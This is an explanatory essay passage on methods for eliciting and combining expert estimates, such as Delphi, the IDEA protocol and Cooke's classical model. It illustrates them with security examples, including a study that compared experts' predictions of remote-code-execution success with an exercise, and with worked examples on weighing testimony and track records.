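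4. The panellists answer again, and may change their minds or not.
5. The organiser repeats the last two steps until the panel agrees or its answers stop moving. If it never agrees, the organiser can average the final answers.

Anonymity is essential, because it keeps the most senior panellist from setting the answer in the first round, as Le points out.

*Solutions for counteracting human deception in social engineering attacks* (Campbell, 2018) used the method to look for defences against social engineering, which means tricking people into breaking security rules. The panel was 20 practitioners from a professional association for information security. Over three rounds, Campbell condensed their answers and sent them back for rating. The panel agreed on three main problems: compromised data, ineffective practices and a lack of ongoing education, and recommended education, policies, processes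 and continuous training.

This is decent evidence that practitioners favour training, but it does not show how many attacks training would stop. Campbell lists the lack of earlier data on effective defences as a limitation of the study, so the panellists had little besides their own experience to draw on. Le says that a Delphi study supports a claim about expert consensus "and nothing stronger", and that papers often mistakenly report the consensus as evidence of effectiveness.

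A panel's recommendation of training can be weak evidence that training works. Suppose a panel like this would recommend training with probability 95 per cent if training works well, and 80 per cent if it hardly works, because training is the standard advice. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.2. An organisation could test whether training works by training a random half of its departments and then sending everyone test emails.

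Panellists may also come to agree because they are uncomfortable being the odd one out, rather than because they heard a good argument, and their final ratings look the same either way. A panel's ranking also might not last. Le describes a study that used a panel of 29 professionals to help rank 33 criteria for adopting "zero trust", an approach in which a network trusts no user or device by default. The researchers noted that the ranking could reverse when conditions changed.

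### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. It is a modified Delphi study in which the experts talk to each other but don't have to agree. Methods Blog's *Who to Trust?* (2018) presents it as a practical combination of the best steps from earlier procedures, meant for ecology and conservation. It has four stages:

1. Investigate: a diverse group of experts clarifies what the questions mean and looks at the evidence. Each expert then makes a private first estimate.
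2. Discuss: the experts see how their estimates compare with the others', and a facilitator helps them to work out why they differ.
3. Estimate: each expert makes a second private estimate.
4. Aggregate: the analyst combines the second estimates mathematically, usually by averaging them.

For a quantity, each estimate consists of four answers. The bank could ask:

1. "Of the next 1,000 callers who pose as a customer, what is the lowest number that could plausibly get past the check?"
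2. "What is the highest number that plausibly could?"
3. "What is your best estimate?"
4. "How confident are you, from 50 to 100 per cent, that the true number lies between your lowest and highest?"

People who start with a best estimate tend to stay too close to it, so the questions about the lowest and highest numbers come first. For the probability of a single event, the experts give a lowest, highest and best estimate and skip the question about confidence.

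The analyst uses the confidence answers to convert everyone's range to the same confidence level, such as 90 per cent. If an investigator gives a lowest value of 2, a highest of 12 and a best estimate of 5, with 60 per cent confidence, the analyst usually multiplies the distance from the best estimate to each end by 90/60, or 1.5. The distance below the best estimate grows from 3 to 4.5 and the distance above it from 7 to 10.5, so the new range is 0.5 to 15.5. This is only a convention, and it can produce impossible values, such as a negative number of callers, which the analyst has to cut off. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, used the four-question format with 76 participants, who estimated 14 events.

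The main advantage over a Delphi study is that experts can find out during the discussion that they understood a question differently, without pressure to settle on one answer. In the study reported in *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* (2025), 33 participants from eight countries scored possible future developments. They tried to agree on what technical terms meant, but not on the scores, which stayed anonymous in both rounds. But a persuasive speaker can still mislead the group, and a private second estimate only partly protects against that.

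To find out whether the experts estimate well, the analyst has to ask them questions with known answers, which neither procedure includes in its basic form.

### Cooke's classical model

In the 1970s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission made the first attempt to standardise the use of expert judgement, and found that experts differed widely, which left the problem of whom to believe. In 1988, Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed scoring experts against real data, and Cooke developed the idea into what he called the classical model. Each expert answers the target questions, which the analyst needs answered, and some calibration questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. The analyst gives more weight to experts who did well on the calibration questions.

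For every question, the expert states three numbers:

- the 5th percentile, which the true value has a 5 per cent chance of falling below;
- the 50th percentile, or median, which it is equally likely to fall above or below;
- the 95th percentile, which it has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding.

The expert is therefore claiming a 90 per cent chance that the true value lies between the outer two numbers.

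#### Choosing the calibration questions

Calibration questions have to come from the experts' own field. Colson and Cooke warn against general-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, because experts answer them no better than other people, and doing well on them does not predict doing well on questions from the field. The bank could ask its experts how many frauds of a certain type a rival recorded last quarter, if the figure is due to be published next month.

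Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, prefer calibration questions about the future of the same subject as the target questions. When those are not available, they accept questions about the past or about a closely related subject. They want calibration questions in exactly the same format as the target questions, since skill at one type of estimate may not carry over to another. They advise using at least 15 calibration questions in most studies, though ten has been usual. An expert who helps write the questions can't be on the panel.

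#### The statistical accuracy score

An expert's three percentiles divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is statistically accurate, the true values should fall into these intervals with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The analyst counts how often they actually did, and writes the shares as s. The score is

statistical accuracy = 1 − F(2N · I(s, p)), where I(s, p) = Σ s ln(s/p)

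N is the number of calibration questions. I(s, p) measures how far the actual shares are from the expected ones, and is zero when they match exactly. An empty interval adds nothing to the sum. F is the chi-square distribution function with 3 degrees of freedom, which turns the distance into a probability. The score is roughly the probability that a statistically accurate expert would do at least this badly by chance, so a high score is good.

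Suppose two fraud investigators, A and B, each answer ten calibration questions:

| Where the true value fell | Expected in ten | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5th percentile | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Between the 5th and 50th | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Between the 50th and 95th | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Above the 95th percentile | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |

A's shares are (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1), so

I = 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) ≈ 0.044

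Multiplying by 2N, which is 20, gives 0.89, and the score is 1 − F(0.89), or about 0.83. This is the best possible score with ten questions, because the number of true values in each interval must be a whole number.

B's shares are (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3), so

I = 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) + 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45) ≈ 0.751

Multiplying by 20 gives 15.0, and the score is about 0.002. B claimed to be 90 per cent sure each time, but was wrong on six questions out of ten. (Hanea and Nane use the same shares as an example and put the score at around one in a hundred, which seems to be a slip.)

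Differences between good scores mean little. Hanea and Nane imagine two experts who give identical answers to ten questions, except that one of them gets the median exactly right on four. That expert scores 0.39 and the other 0.83, because the formula counts an exact hit as falling in the lower interval. They also show that the chi-square distribution is a poor approximation with only ten questions, and therefore recommend treating any score above about 0.05 as good. This is sensible for judging experts, but the model's weights depend on the exact scores, so the expert with four exact medians would still get less than half the weight of the other.

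#### The information score

An expert could be statistically accurate by giving very wide ranges, which would be of little use to anyone. The information score therefore rewards experts for concentrating their probability. For each question it is

information = Σ p ln(p/r)

where r is the share of the whole plausible range that each interval covers. The analyst usually takes this range from the lowest to the highest number that any expert gave, including the true value if it is known, and adds 10 per cent at each end. For a percentage, the range can simply be 0 to 100. An expert who gives percentiles of 30, 50 and 70 then scores 0.55, while one who gives 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.1. The expert's overall score is the average over all the questions.

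An expert who gives a wide range can still get a high score. Percentiles of 15, 17 and 75 also score about 1.1, because the expert has put 45 per cent of the probability between 15 and 17.

#### The cutoff and the weights

The analyst multiplies the two scores together, and gives no weight to experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cutoff:

weight ∝ statistical accuracy × information, if statistical accuracy ≥ cutoff; otherwise 0

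The analyst then scales the weights so that they add up to 1. To choose the cutoff, the analyst tries different values, scores each resulting weighted combination of experts as if it were another expert, and keeps the cutoff that gives the best combined score on the calibration questions. In a common variant, an expert's weight also varies by question and is higher where the expert gave a more informative answer.

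B can't make up for poor statistical accuracy by giving narrow ranges. Suppose B's information score is 1.5 and A's is 0.5. According to Colson and Cooke, information scores within a study typically differ by a factor of about three, whereas statistical accuracy varies by several orders of magnitude. A's combined score is 0.83 × 0.5, or about 0.41, and B's is 0.0018 × 1.5, or about 0.003. Even without a cutoff, B would get less than 1 per cent of the weight. To match A, B would need an information score about 460 times A's, but in the older studies that Hanea and Nane examined, the highest score was only about 15 times the lowest. If B gave narrower ranges to raise the information score, even more of the true values would probably fall outside them.

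Colson and Cooke describe a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes in which nine experts answered 13 calibration questions on topics such as fish catches and spending on sport fishing. The expert with the highest information score, 2.34, had a statistical accuracy of about two in a billion and received no weight. Only two experts received any weight, and one of them, whose information score was just 0.42, received 65 per cent. The combination of these two scored 0.93 for statistical accuracy, compared with 0.04 for an equal average of all nine.

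### Whether the weights work

Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies that used the classical model between 2006 and March 2015. Only 87 of 320 experts, or 27 per cent, had a statistical accuracy score above 0.05. More than half scored below 0.005, and about a third scored below 0.0001. These were established experts, so knowing a subject well evidently doesn't mean that someone can accurately judge how uncertain they are about it.

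Equally weighted averages of the same experts' judgements did much better, and none scored below 0.04. Averaging helps because the combined range is wider than most individual ones, so the true value is less likely to fall outside it. An analyst who can't ask calibration questions can therefore still do reasonably well by averaging. It is harder to tell whether performance weights improve on equal ones.

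Performance weights nearly always beat equal weights on the questions used to set them, but the analyst chose the weights to do well on those questions, so a fair test needs different ones. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, set the weights with 80 per cent of the calibration questions in each of 33 studies and tested them on the rest, using every possible split. Performance weights had a better average combined score than equal weights in 26 of the studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result at least that one-sided would be about 1 in 1,000.

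On the questions held back for testing, the performance-weighted combinations had only about 75 per cent of the statistical accuracy of the equal averages, a loss that Colson and Cooke call the out-of-sample penalty. But they were twice as informative, which gave them a higher combined score. Colson and Cooke consider the loss small, given how widely individual experts' scores vary. That is fair, but a safety engineer who is mainly worried about missing a disaster might reasonably prefer the wider ranges of an equal average.

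None of the 33 studies had data on the target questions, which is why they needed experts. The results show that performance on some calibration questions predicts performance on others. Applying these results to the target questions requires a further assumption that performance carries over to them, which cannot be tested by splitting the calibration questions differently.

#### Clemen's objection

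The decision analyst Robert Clemen was the first to ask how the weights perform on new questions. In 2008, he removed one calibration question at a time from 14 older studies, recalculated the weights and tested them on the missing question. Performance weights did better in nine of the studies. This is weak evidence, because if the methods were equally good, performance weights would still have a 21 per cent chance of doing better in nine or more. Later researchers who used the same test on more studies got conflicting results.

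Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, and illustrated this with a coin. One expert gives heads a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and the combined forecast is 0.5. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the expert who favours heads seems to have done better and gets four times the other's weight. The combined forecast for heads rises to 0.68, so the removed tail, which the analyst then uses as the test, has a forecast probability of only 0.32. Removing a head has the reverse effect. Over ten tosses, the recalculated forecasts give the actual results a probability about 100 times lower than the original forecast did, although the original was sound.

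This is a good reply to Clemen's test, although the weights in the coin example are simpler than those of the classical model. The same bias presumably affects Colson and Cooke's test to some extent, so 26 out of 33 may be a slight understatement. Cooke invented the method and so is not a neutral judge of it, but Justin Eggstaff and two colleagues had earlier made a similar comparison without him, and performance weights did better in 45 of 62 studies.

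Critics, including Clemen, also object that the statistical accuracy score is not a proper scoring rule, meaning one under which experts get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. Cooke replies that the combined score, with its cutoff, has this property when there are very many questions. Most studies have about ten, so his reply is only partly reassuring.

#### Questions that share a surprise

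The formula for statistical accuracy assumes that the calibration questions are independent. The bank's questions might all be about the same type of fraud at ten branches in one quarter. If a new scam appears that quarter, all ten true values could be higher than anyone expected. An expert whose ranges are right on average over the years would then seem to have made ten separate mistakes, even though the same scam caused them all.

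*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) reports simulations in which the usual score, applied to related questions, rejected as many as 68 per cent of statistically accurate experts, although it should have rejected 5 per cent. The simplest version of Calleo's correction replaces N, the number of questions in the formula, with an effective number that is lower when the questions are related. In three studies on political violence, on terrorism and conflict, and on oil markets and economic growth, 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

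If A's and B's ten questions were likewise equivalent to only six independent ones, B's score would rise from 0.002 to about 0.03, and A's from 0.83 to 0.91. B would still look inaccurate, but A's accuracy score would be about 31 times B's instead of about 460 times. To make this correction, the analyst has to estimate how closely the questions are related, and Calleo found that conclusions about individual experts depend on how the analyst does this.

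Some of the experts who failed in Colson and Cooke's review may therefore have been unlucky rather than overconfident. But related questions are unlikely to explain the worst scores. An expert who scored below 0.0001 on ten questions would still score below 0.02 if those questions counted as only five independent ones.

### What averaging hides

Once the analyst has the weights, the usual way to combine the experts is a linear pool, which averages their probabilities:

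pooled probability = Σ weight × expert's probability

If one investigator puts the chance that more than 1 in 100 callers get through at 10 per cent and another puts it at 50 per cent, averaging the two estimates with equal weight gives 30 per cent.

Averaging the experts' percentiles can make the result far too confident. Suppose one expert's percentiles are 5, 15 and 25, and another's are 40, 50 and 60. The averages are 22.5, 32.5 and 42.5, which puts a 90 per cent chance on the true value lying between 22.5 and 42.5. Under the classical model's assumptions, each expert gave that range only about 13 per cent. The linear pool gives a 90 per cent range from about 6 to 59, which reflects the disagreement. Combinations made by averaging percentiles scored below 0.05 for statistical accuracy in 18 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies.

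A linear pool can still hide a disagreement if the analyst reduces it to one number. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (Shaffer and Voicu, 2026) uses a pool to estimate how well a security control, such as a network filter, prevents attackers from exploiting software flaws. In its illustrative example, eight experts each give a median for the control's effectiveness and a value they think it has a 90 per cent chance of staying below. They also rate their own expertise. Shaffer and Voicu fit a probability curve to each expert's two numbers, then average the eight curves twice, once with equal weights and once weighted by the self-ratings. They take the mean and median of each average and use the lowest of these four numbers in the rest of the model.

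The self-ratings are a poor basis for weights. Shaffer and Voicu concede that doing arithmetic with such ratings is not valid, and call it a practical compromise. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (2023) notes that more confident people are no more accurate on average. Experts' ratings of each other are not much better. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which these ratings matched people's experience and publications but not their performance. A few calibration questions, perhaps about the results of recent tests at similar organisations, would give a better basis.

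Shaffer and Voicu point out that the pool preserves disagreement, but most of that disagreement is lost when they reduce the pool to one number. Suppose four of the eight experts think that a control stops 90 per cent of attacks, and the other four think it stops 30 per cent. The average is 60 per cent, which none of them believes. Shaffer and Voicu call the lowest of several averages "conservative", which is a little generous because that average may still be far above what the pessimists expect.

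Using a single average of the experts' estimates also causes errors later in the calculation. Suppose an attacker has to get past two controls. Optimistic experts give each control a 90 per cent chance of stopping the attacker, and pessimistic experts give each 30 per cent. They disagree about both controls for the same reason, so one group is right about both, and each group is equally likely to be right. If the analyst uses the average of 60 per cent for each control, the attacker's chance of getting past both is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. But the chance is 1 per cent if the optimists are right and 49 per cent if the pessimists are right, so the correct average is 25 per cent.

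Before averaging the experts' estimates, it is worth asking what kind of attacker each of them had in mind. If four imagined automated attacks and the other four imagined a skilled intruder, both groups may be right, and the organisation needs a separate estimate for each threat.

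## How accurate security experts' estimates have been

It is also hard to tell how accurate experts' estimates are when the experts picture different attacks. This happened in *Success Rate of Remote Code Execution Attacks* (Holm, Sommestad and colleagues, 2012), one of the few studies to compare computer-security experts' estimates with real attempts. The researchers asked participants in a cyber defence exercise how often certain attacks would succeed, then counted how often they did. The answers implied a success rate of about 80 per cent, but only 33 per cent of the observed attempts succeeded. The gap may not mean that the participants estimated badly, because the questionnaire did not define what counted as an attack.

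### The Baltic Cyber Shield study

The Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence in Tallinn ran the exercise, Baltic Cyber Shield, on computer networks built to imitate those of a critical industry. Six blue teams of six to ten people each defended a network, and a red team of sixteen attacked them. Most participants were computer-security specialists from northern European governments, armed forces, companies and universities.

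Before the exercise, the researchers gave the questionnaire to everyone on the blue and red teams. Only fifteen people (between 20 and 29 per cent) completed it, and apparently all of them were on the blue team. This would mean that defenders were estimating how well attackers would do, although they had to imagine carrying out the attack themselves.

The attacks were of a type called remote code execution, in which an attacker uses a software flaw to make someone else's computer run the attacker's instructions. In every scenario the attacker could reach the target and had a tool for exploiting a flaw in it. The eight scenarios were the possible combinations of three conditions:

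- whether the attacker was a legitimate user of the service under attack;
- whether the flaw was of high or medium severity;
- whether the machine had non-executable memory, a protection that stops a computer from running instructions hidden among its data.

The average estimates ranged from 43 to 86 per cent. The researchers fitted a formula to the answers:

P = 62.59 + 14.21A + 3.69E

P is the percentage of attacks that succeed. A is 1 if the attacker is a legitimate user and −1 if not, and E is 1 for a high-severity flaw and −1 for a medium-severity one. Being a legitimate user therefore adds about 28 percentage points to P, and having a high-severity flaw instead of a medium one adds about 7.

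The formula leaves out non-executable memory because this protection made no significant difference to the experts' answers. In three of the four pairs of scenarios that differed only in this protection, the average estimate of the attack's chance of success was higher with the protection than without it. The protection is unlikely to help an attacker, so this was probably noise, but it suggests that differences of a few points between these estimates mean little.

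The researchers could check only one scenario, because all the machines they observed in the exercise had high-severity flaws and lacked non-executable memory. They also treated the attackers as legitimate users, so the formula gives a prediction of 62.59 + 14.21 + 3.69, or about 80.5 per cent.

To count the attempts, the researchers recorded traffic to seven systems on each blue team's network that outsiders could reach directly. They excluded one team, which had misunderstood the scoring and blocked all traffic to these systems. Detection software raised about three million alarms, about 19,000 of them for traffic from the red team's computers that looked like remote code execution. The researchers merged alarms for traffic from the same computer to the same service within 30 seconds, which left 169 attempts. They counted 56 successes, using the red team's screenshots and notes from observers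 who sat with the team.

| System | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| External firewall | 9 | 7 | 77.8% |
| Customer portal | 16 | 9 | 56.3% |
| Public website | 40 | 17 | 42.5% |
| E-mail | 23 | 8 | 34.8% |
| News | 21 | 5 | 23.8% |
| Historian (industrial records) | 42 | 9 | 21.4% |
| Name and time server | 18 | 1 | 5.6% |
| All | 169 | 56 | 33.1% |

The number of attempts depends partly on the 30-second rule, but a different rule would have had to lower it a lot to make the prediction correct. The 56 successes would give a success rate of 80.5 per cent only if there had been about 70 attempts.

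The researchers also did not know whether the attackers were legitimate users of each service. If they never were, the formula gives 52 per cent, which is still much too high. The prediction does fit the firewall, but Holm and colleagues think it unlikely that the respondents had the firewall in mind, because the individual estimates for this scenario ranged from 50 to 99 per cent.

Attack success rates on these seven similar-looking systems differed by a factor of about 14, so the formula must have been missing something important. Respondents had named five missing factors, such as system updates, and no two people named the same one. A 2011 paper on the same survey, Holm, Sommestad and colleagues' *Expert Assessment on the Probability of Successful Remote Code Execution Attacks*, described this lack of overlap as "suggesting a high validity". The 2012 paper, which compared the estimates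 with the attacks, omits the phrase and says that the model needs more variables. Both papers used the same survey answers, which shows how easily experts' answers can reassure researchers who don't yet have anything to check them against.

### What counted as an attack

The questionnaire asked people to imagine they were to "carry out an arbitrary code execution attack against a service" on a blue team's machine. Some may have pictured a single run of a tool, which is roughly what the researchers counted, and others an attacker who adjusts the tool and tries again. If each try has a 33.1 per cent chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in four tries is 80 per cent, almost exactly the model's prediction. An expert who pictured about four tries could therefore have answered "80 per cent" and correctly judged how hard the machines were to break into.

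Holm and colleagues point out that the red team broke into all seven systems at least once, so the success rate was 100 per cent if a whole campaign against a system counts as one attack. The prediction of 80.5 per cent would then have been too low.

But 100 per cent overstates the attackers' success. The figures cover five teams, each of which presumably had its own copy of the seven systems, making 35 machines. The red team broke into a name and time server only once, so at least four of the five copies were never compromised. The published totals don't show which copies of the other systems were compromised, but the red team must have broken into between 7 and 31 of the 35 machines, or between 20 and 89 per cent. The experts' estimate was much too high, too low or about right, depending on the definition used.

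According to the abstract of the 2012 paper, experts generally give "fairly inaccurate advice" on questions this broad. That conclusion follows if everyone was thinking of a single run. If some weren't, part of the spread between 50 and 99 per cent may reflect different definitions rather than different beliefs about the machines, and the average combines answers to different questions.

The researchers had taken some trouble over the questionnaire. They drew a picture of each scenario and included a training section on the scales and terms, and nobody had serious difficulty with any question. But people can answer an ambiguous question without difficulty because each of them sees only one meaning. Two separate questions would have avoided the problem:

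1. "Of 100 separate runs of a tool against this mail server, how many would give the attacker control of it?"
2. "If the red team keeps trying until the exercise ends, how many of the six teams' mail servers will it control at least once?"

Asking both also makes it obvious to respondents that the answers can differ.

Questions should ask about things observers can record. The questionnaire asked about attacks on a service, such as a web server, but the red team and observers did not always note which service an attacker had used, so the researchers could calculate success rates only for whole systems. It also asked for a single percentage and a confidence rating from 1 to 5. Researchers could have checked whether the true value fell inside a range, but they can't check a rating of 4 out of 5 in this way. Respondents asked afterwards to be allowed to give probability distributions.

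### Picking the better experts

The closest of the fifteen estimates, 50 per cent, came from someone with 13 years' experience who had rated their own expertise at 3 out of 5, slightly below the group's average. Many of the others had more experience, a higher self-rating or both, so an analyst who relied on self-ratings would have preferred someone less accurate. But one question is very weak evidence of who is the better expert, because someone would have come closest even if all fifteen had been guessing.

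*Indicators of expert judgement and their significance* (2014) provides better evidence, from four surveys on computer security with 271 participants. Neither experience nor self-rated expertise correlated significantly with how well participants' estimates matched observations. Agreement with the other experts was a somewhat better indicator, with an average correlation of 0.407. Measuring agreement may help an analyst choose among the members of a group, but it can't reveal a mistake they all share.

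Holm and colleagues recommend giving more weight to better experts, perhaps with the classical model. This would have helped at Baltic Cyber Shield, but even the best possible weights would have given 50 per cent, 17 points too high for a single run, because a weighted average can't be lower than the lowest estimate in it. Rewording the question might have helped more.

### Estimates for 24 scenarios and tests of ready-made tools

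Sommestad, Holm and Ekstedt (2012), in *Estimates of success rates of remote arbitrary code execution attacks*, used the classical model to weight experts' estimates for 24 scenarios. They turned to experts because there were no figures on how often such attacks succeeded. The expected success rates ranged from 15 to 67 per cent in the sixteen scenarios where the target was a server, which waits for other computers to connect to it, and from 43 to 67 per cent in the eight where the target was a client, such as a web browser.

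Five years later, two of them, Holm and Sommestad (2017), tried attacks on servers. In *So long, and thanks for only using readily available scripts*, they report 1,223 attempts with ready-made tools on 204 vulnerable machines in a closed test network. Only eight attempts (about 0.7 per cent) succeeded, all with the same tool. Even the experts' lowest estimate for servers is about 23 times as high, but this does not show that the experts were wrong by that much.

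The 2017 experiment tested whether someone could break in by following instructions and pushing buttons. It therefore provides little evidence about skilled attackers, who can adapt a tool to its target. The researchers also chose the tools from the results of an automatic scan, and such scanners sometimes report flaws that don't exist. Some attempts may therefore have targeted flaws that weren't there, whereas respondents to the Baltic questionnaire were told to assume that the flaw existed.

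The two researchers also counted attempts in a way that lowers the success rate. Holm and Rodhe write in *A Model for Predicting the Likelihood of Successful Exploitation* that the 1,223 attempts came from 45 tools in different configurations. A tool may have separate settings for different versions of a program, and it usually fails with the wrong setting. In their own larger test, published in 2020, Holm and Rodhe tried every version setting if the tool couldn't choose one automatically, and counted each try as an attempt. An attacker who had found out the version first would have skipped most of these attempts.

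The larger test also shows that success depends heavily on the choice of tool. Holm and Rodhe attacked servers and other software on 1,179 machines, and 185 of their 5,839 attempts (3.2 per cent) succeeded. Of the 194 tools, 157 never worked. But the tool that produced all eight successes in 2017 worked in 40 of 53 attempts (75 per cent), a higher rate than any estimate for the 24 scenarios. Holm and Rodhe note that real attackers generally avoid unreliable tools, because a failed attempt can alert the victim or crash the target. The average success rate across all available tools is therefore a poor guide to how often attackers succeed with the tools they choose.

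None of this shows that the estimates for the 24 scenarios were right. To check them, someone would have to recreate the scenarios with the attackers and the definition of success that the experts had in mind.

These percentages are also too old to be much of a guide to attacks today. Holm and Sommestad concluded in 2017 that attacks on servers were still too complicated for novices. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a trial that ended in January 2026, nearly all of the 157 participants still failed to complete the harder attacks, with or without help from an AI model. But by June, according to RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, attacks that non-experts could not manage in 2025 had become broadly accessible to them. The older studies are still useful evidence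 of how well experts judge.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Some recent comparisons from companies that sell training exercises are weaker evidence than the Baltic study. Immersive's *Cyber Workforce Benchmark Report* (2025) compares what organisations believe about their readiness with results from 1.8 million exercises and practice sessions. The exercise data are anonymous and separate from the survey, so the comparison can't show whether the confident people did badly. The company's *2025 Cyber Workforce Report* says that veterans score about 80 per cent on familiar types of incident but lag behind on new ones. The accompanying figure, a 14 per cent fall in senior staff's participation in exercises involving AI, measures attendance rather than skill.

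Halldale's *AI Confidence Outpaces Actual Cybersecurity Readiness Scores* (2026) summarises similar research by SimSpace, another such company. In that research, 78 per cent of security leaders were highly confident in their defences, while teams scored "as low as 30%" in exercises. The lowest scores don't show how a typical team did, and leaders who were confident in their defences hadn't predicted any particular score.

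There is much better evidence about how accurate security officials are in general, but it does not cover their estimates of how often defences fail. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses 63,130 judgements about international affairs, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, made by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Statements that officials gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true only 57 per cent of the time, and those they gave a 10 per cent chance were true 32 per cent of the time. All nineteen groups of officials were overconfident, but two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence.

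These were quick survey answers, and people may do better when they take more care. The same article cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which were systematically underconfident. The officials' results are probably a better guide to a questionnaire like the Baltic one than to a report an analyst spent weeks on.

Researchers sometimes check experts' estimates against the views of other experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a test in which researchers planted three false estimates in a cyberattack scenario and warned the expert reviewing it that some estimates might be false. Each time, the reviewer's views were closer to the original estimate than to the false one. This shows that the reviewer and the researchers agreed, but not that either was right.

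The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) could make a better comparison with fairly little extra work. It tests AI models on computer-security tasks and needs to know how long each task would take a human expert. AISI reports in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that it has timed people on over a third of the tasks and uses experts' estimates for the rest. It says these estimates could be too high or too low. If AISI also asked experts to estimate the timed tasks without seeing the results, it could measure their usual error and correct the other estimates.

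## How testimony is weighed against tests and track records

An analyst often has several kinds of evidence about a defence that point in different directions. Suppose a museum's guards say that the alarm on one model of display case can stay silent when someone opens the case. The maker's tests found no such fault, and the head of security has never known the alarm to fail in twenty years. The odds rule can deal with all of this evidence, provided the analyst can judge how likely each piece would be if the alarm were faulty and if it were sound. (The museum and its figures are invented.)

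### What decides the weight of a report

A guard who opened a case and heard no alarm is a better witness than one who was told about it. Suppose a guard with first-hand knowledge would report a fault with probability 60 per cent if the alarm has one and 10 per cent if it doesn't, a likelihood ratio of 6. A second guard passes on 90 per cent of these reports, but also has a 20 per cent chance of reporting a fault when the first guard didn't, perhaps by confusing two rooms. The second guard would therefore report a fault with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62 if the alarm is faulty and 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27 if it is sound, which lowers the ratio to about 2.3.

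First-hand witnesses can still misunderstand what they saw. If a cleaner had switched the alarm off that morning, for example, its silence wouldn't be evidence of a fault. The analyst has to check that the conditions match those in the claim, including the model of case and whether the alarm was on. A report about an older model doesn't prove anything about this one, but it belongs in the base rate for similar alarms.

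What a witness stands to gain matters only if it changes what they would say. If a salesman would call the old alarms faulty nine times out of ten whether or not they were, his claim has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence of a fault. The maker's engineer might have a 20 per cent chance of admitting a real fault but only a 1 per cent chance of admitting an imaginary one, so an admission would have a ratio of 20. For the same reason, the locksmiths who called Blaze's method too dangerous to publish gave good evidence that it worked. The engineer's denial would have a ratio of 80/99, or about 0.8, which makes it only weak evidence that there is no fault.

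### Five reports or one

Suppose the prior odds that the alarm has the fault are 1 to 20, a probability of just under 5 per cent. Five guards then report it, each with a likelihood ratio of 6. If they reached their views independently, the ratios multiply:

1/20 × 6⁵ = 7,776/20 ≈ 389

Odds of 389 to 1 are a probability of about 99.7 per cent. But if four of the guards are only repeating what the fifth told them, the analyst has just one report, and the odds are 6 to 20, a probability of about 23 per cent.

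Usually the analyst doesn't know whether the reports are independent or copied, and even a small chance of copying greatly weakens the evidence. If the alarm is sound, five guards would all make the same mistake independently only once in 100,000 times. But if four of them are repeating what the fifth said, a single mistake produces the same five reports, and that happens one time in ten. So if the analyst's prior estimate of the chance of a common source was 10 per cent, the five reports raise the probability of a fault only to about 39 per cent. If it was 1 per cent, they raise it to about 80 per cent.

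Finding out where the existing reports came from is therefore often more useful than collecting a sixth. Asking each guard "How do you know?" will reveal some of the copying. Shared mistakes reveal more, because people who saw the same thing will agree about what was there but seldom invent the same wrong detail. Two people in the locksmith dispute said the trade had known the master-key method for 150 years. That figure is probably wrong, which suggests they got it from the same source.

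The analyst also has to count the guards who report no fault. In this example, each such answer has a likelihood ratio of 40/90. If the museum has twelve guards and seven of them report no fault, the probability of a fault after all twelve answers is about 57 per cent. An analyst who heard only from the five who reported a fault would have put it at 99.7 per cent.

### "I have never seen it fail"

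The head of security's twenty years without a failure need separate treatment, because the statement is a summary of many trials. By the rule of three, n independent trials without a failure put a 95 per cent upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. The rule comes from finding the rate p at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

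For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. If the true rate were higher than this, at least one failure would have occurred more than 95 per cent of the time.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that nobody had died in their series of keyhole operations. By this rule, a surgeon with 60 operations and no deaths can rule out a death rate above 5 per cent, a limit still too high to reassure many patients. The paper gives the rule for more than 30 trials. With fewer, it somewhat overstates the bound. For 12 trials it gives 25 per cent, while the exact figure is 22.

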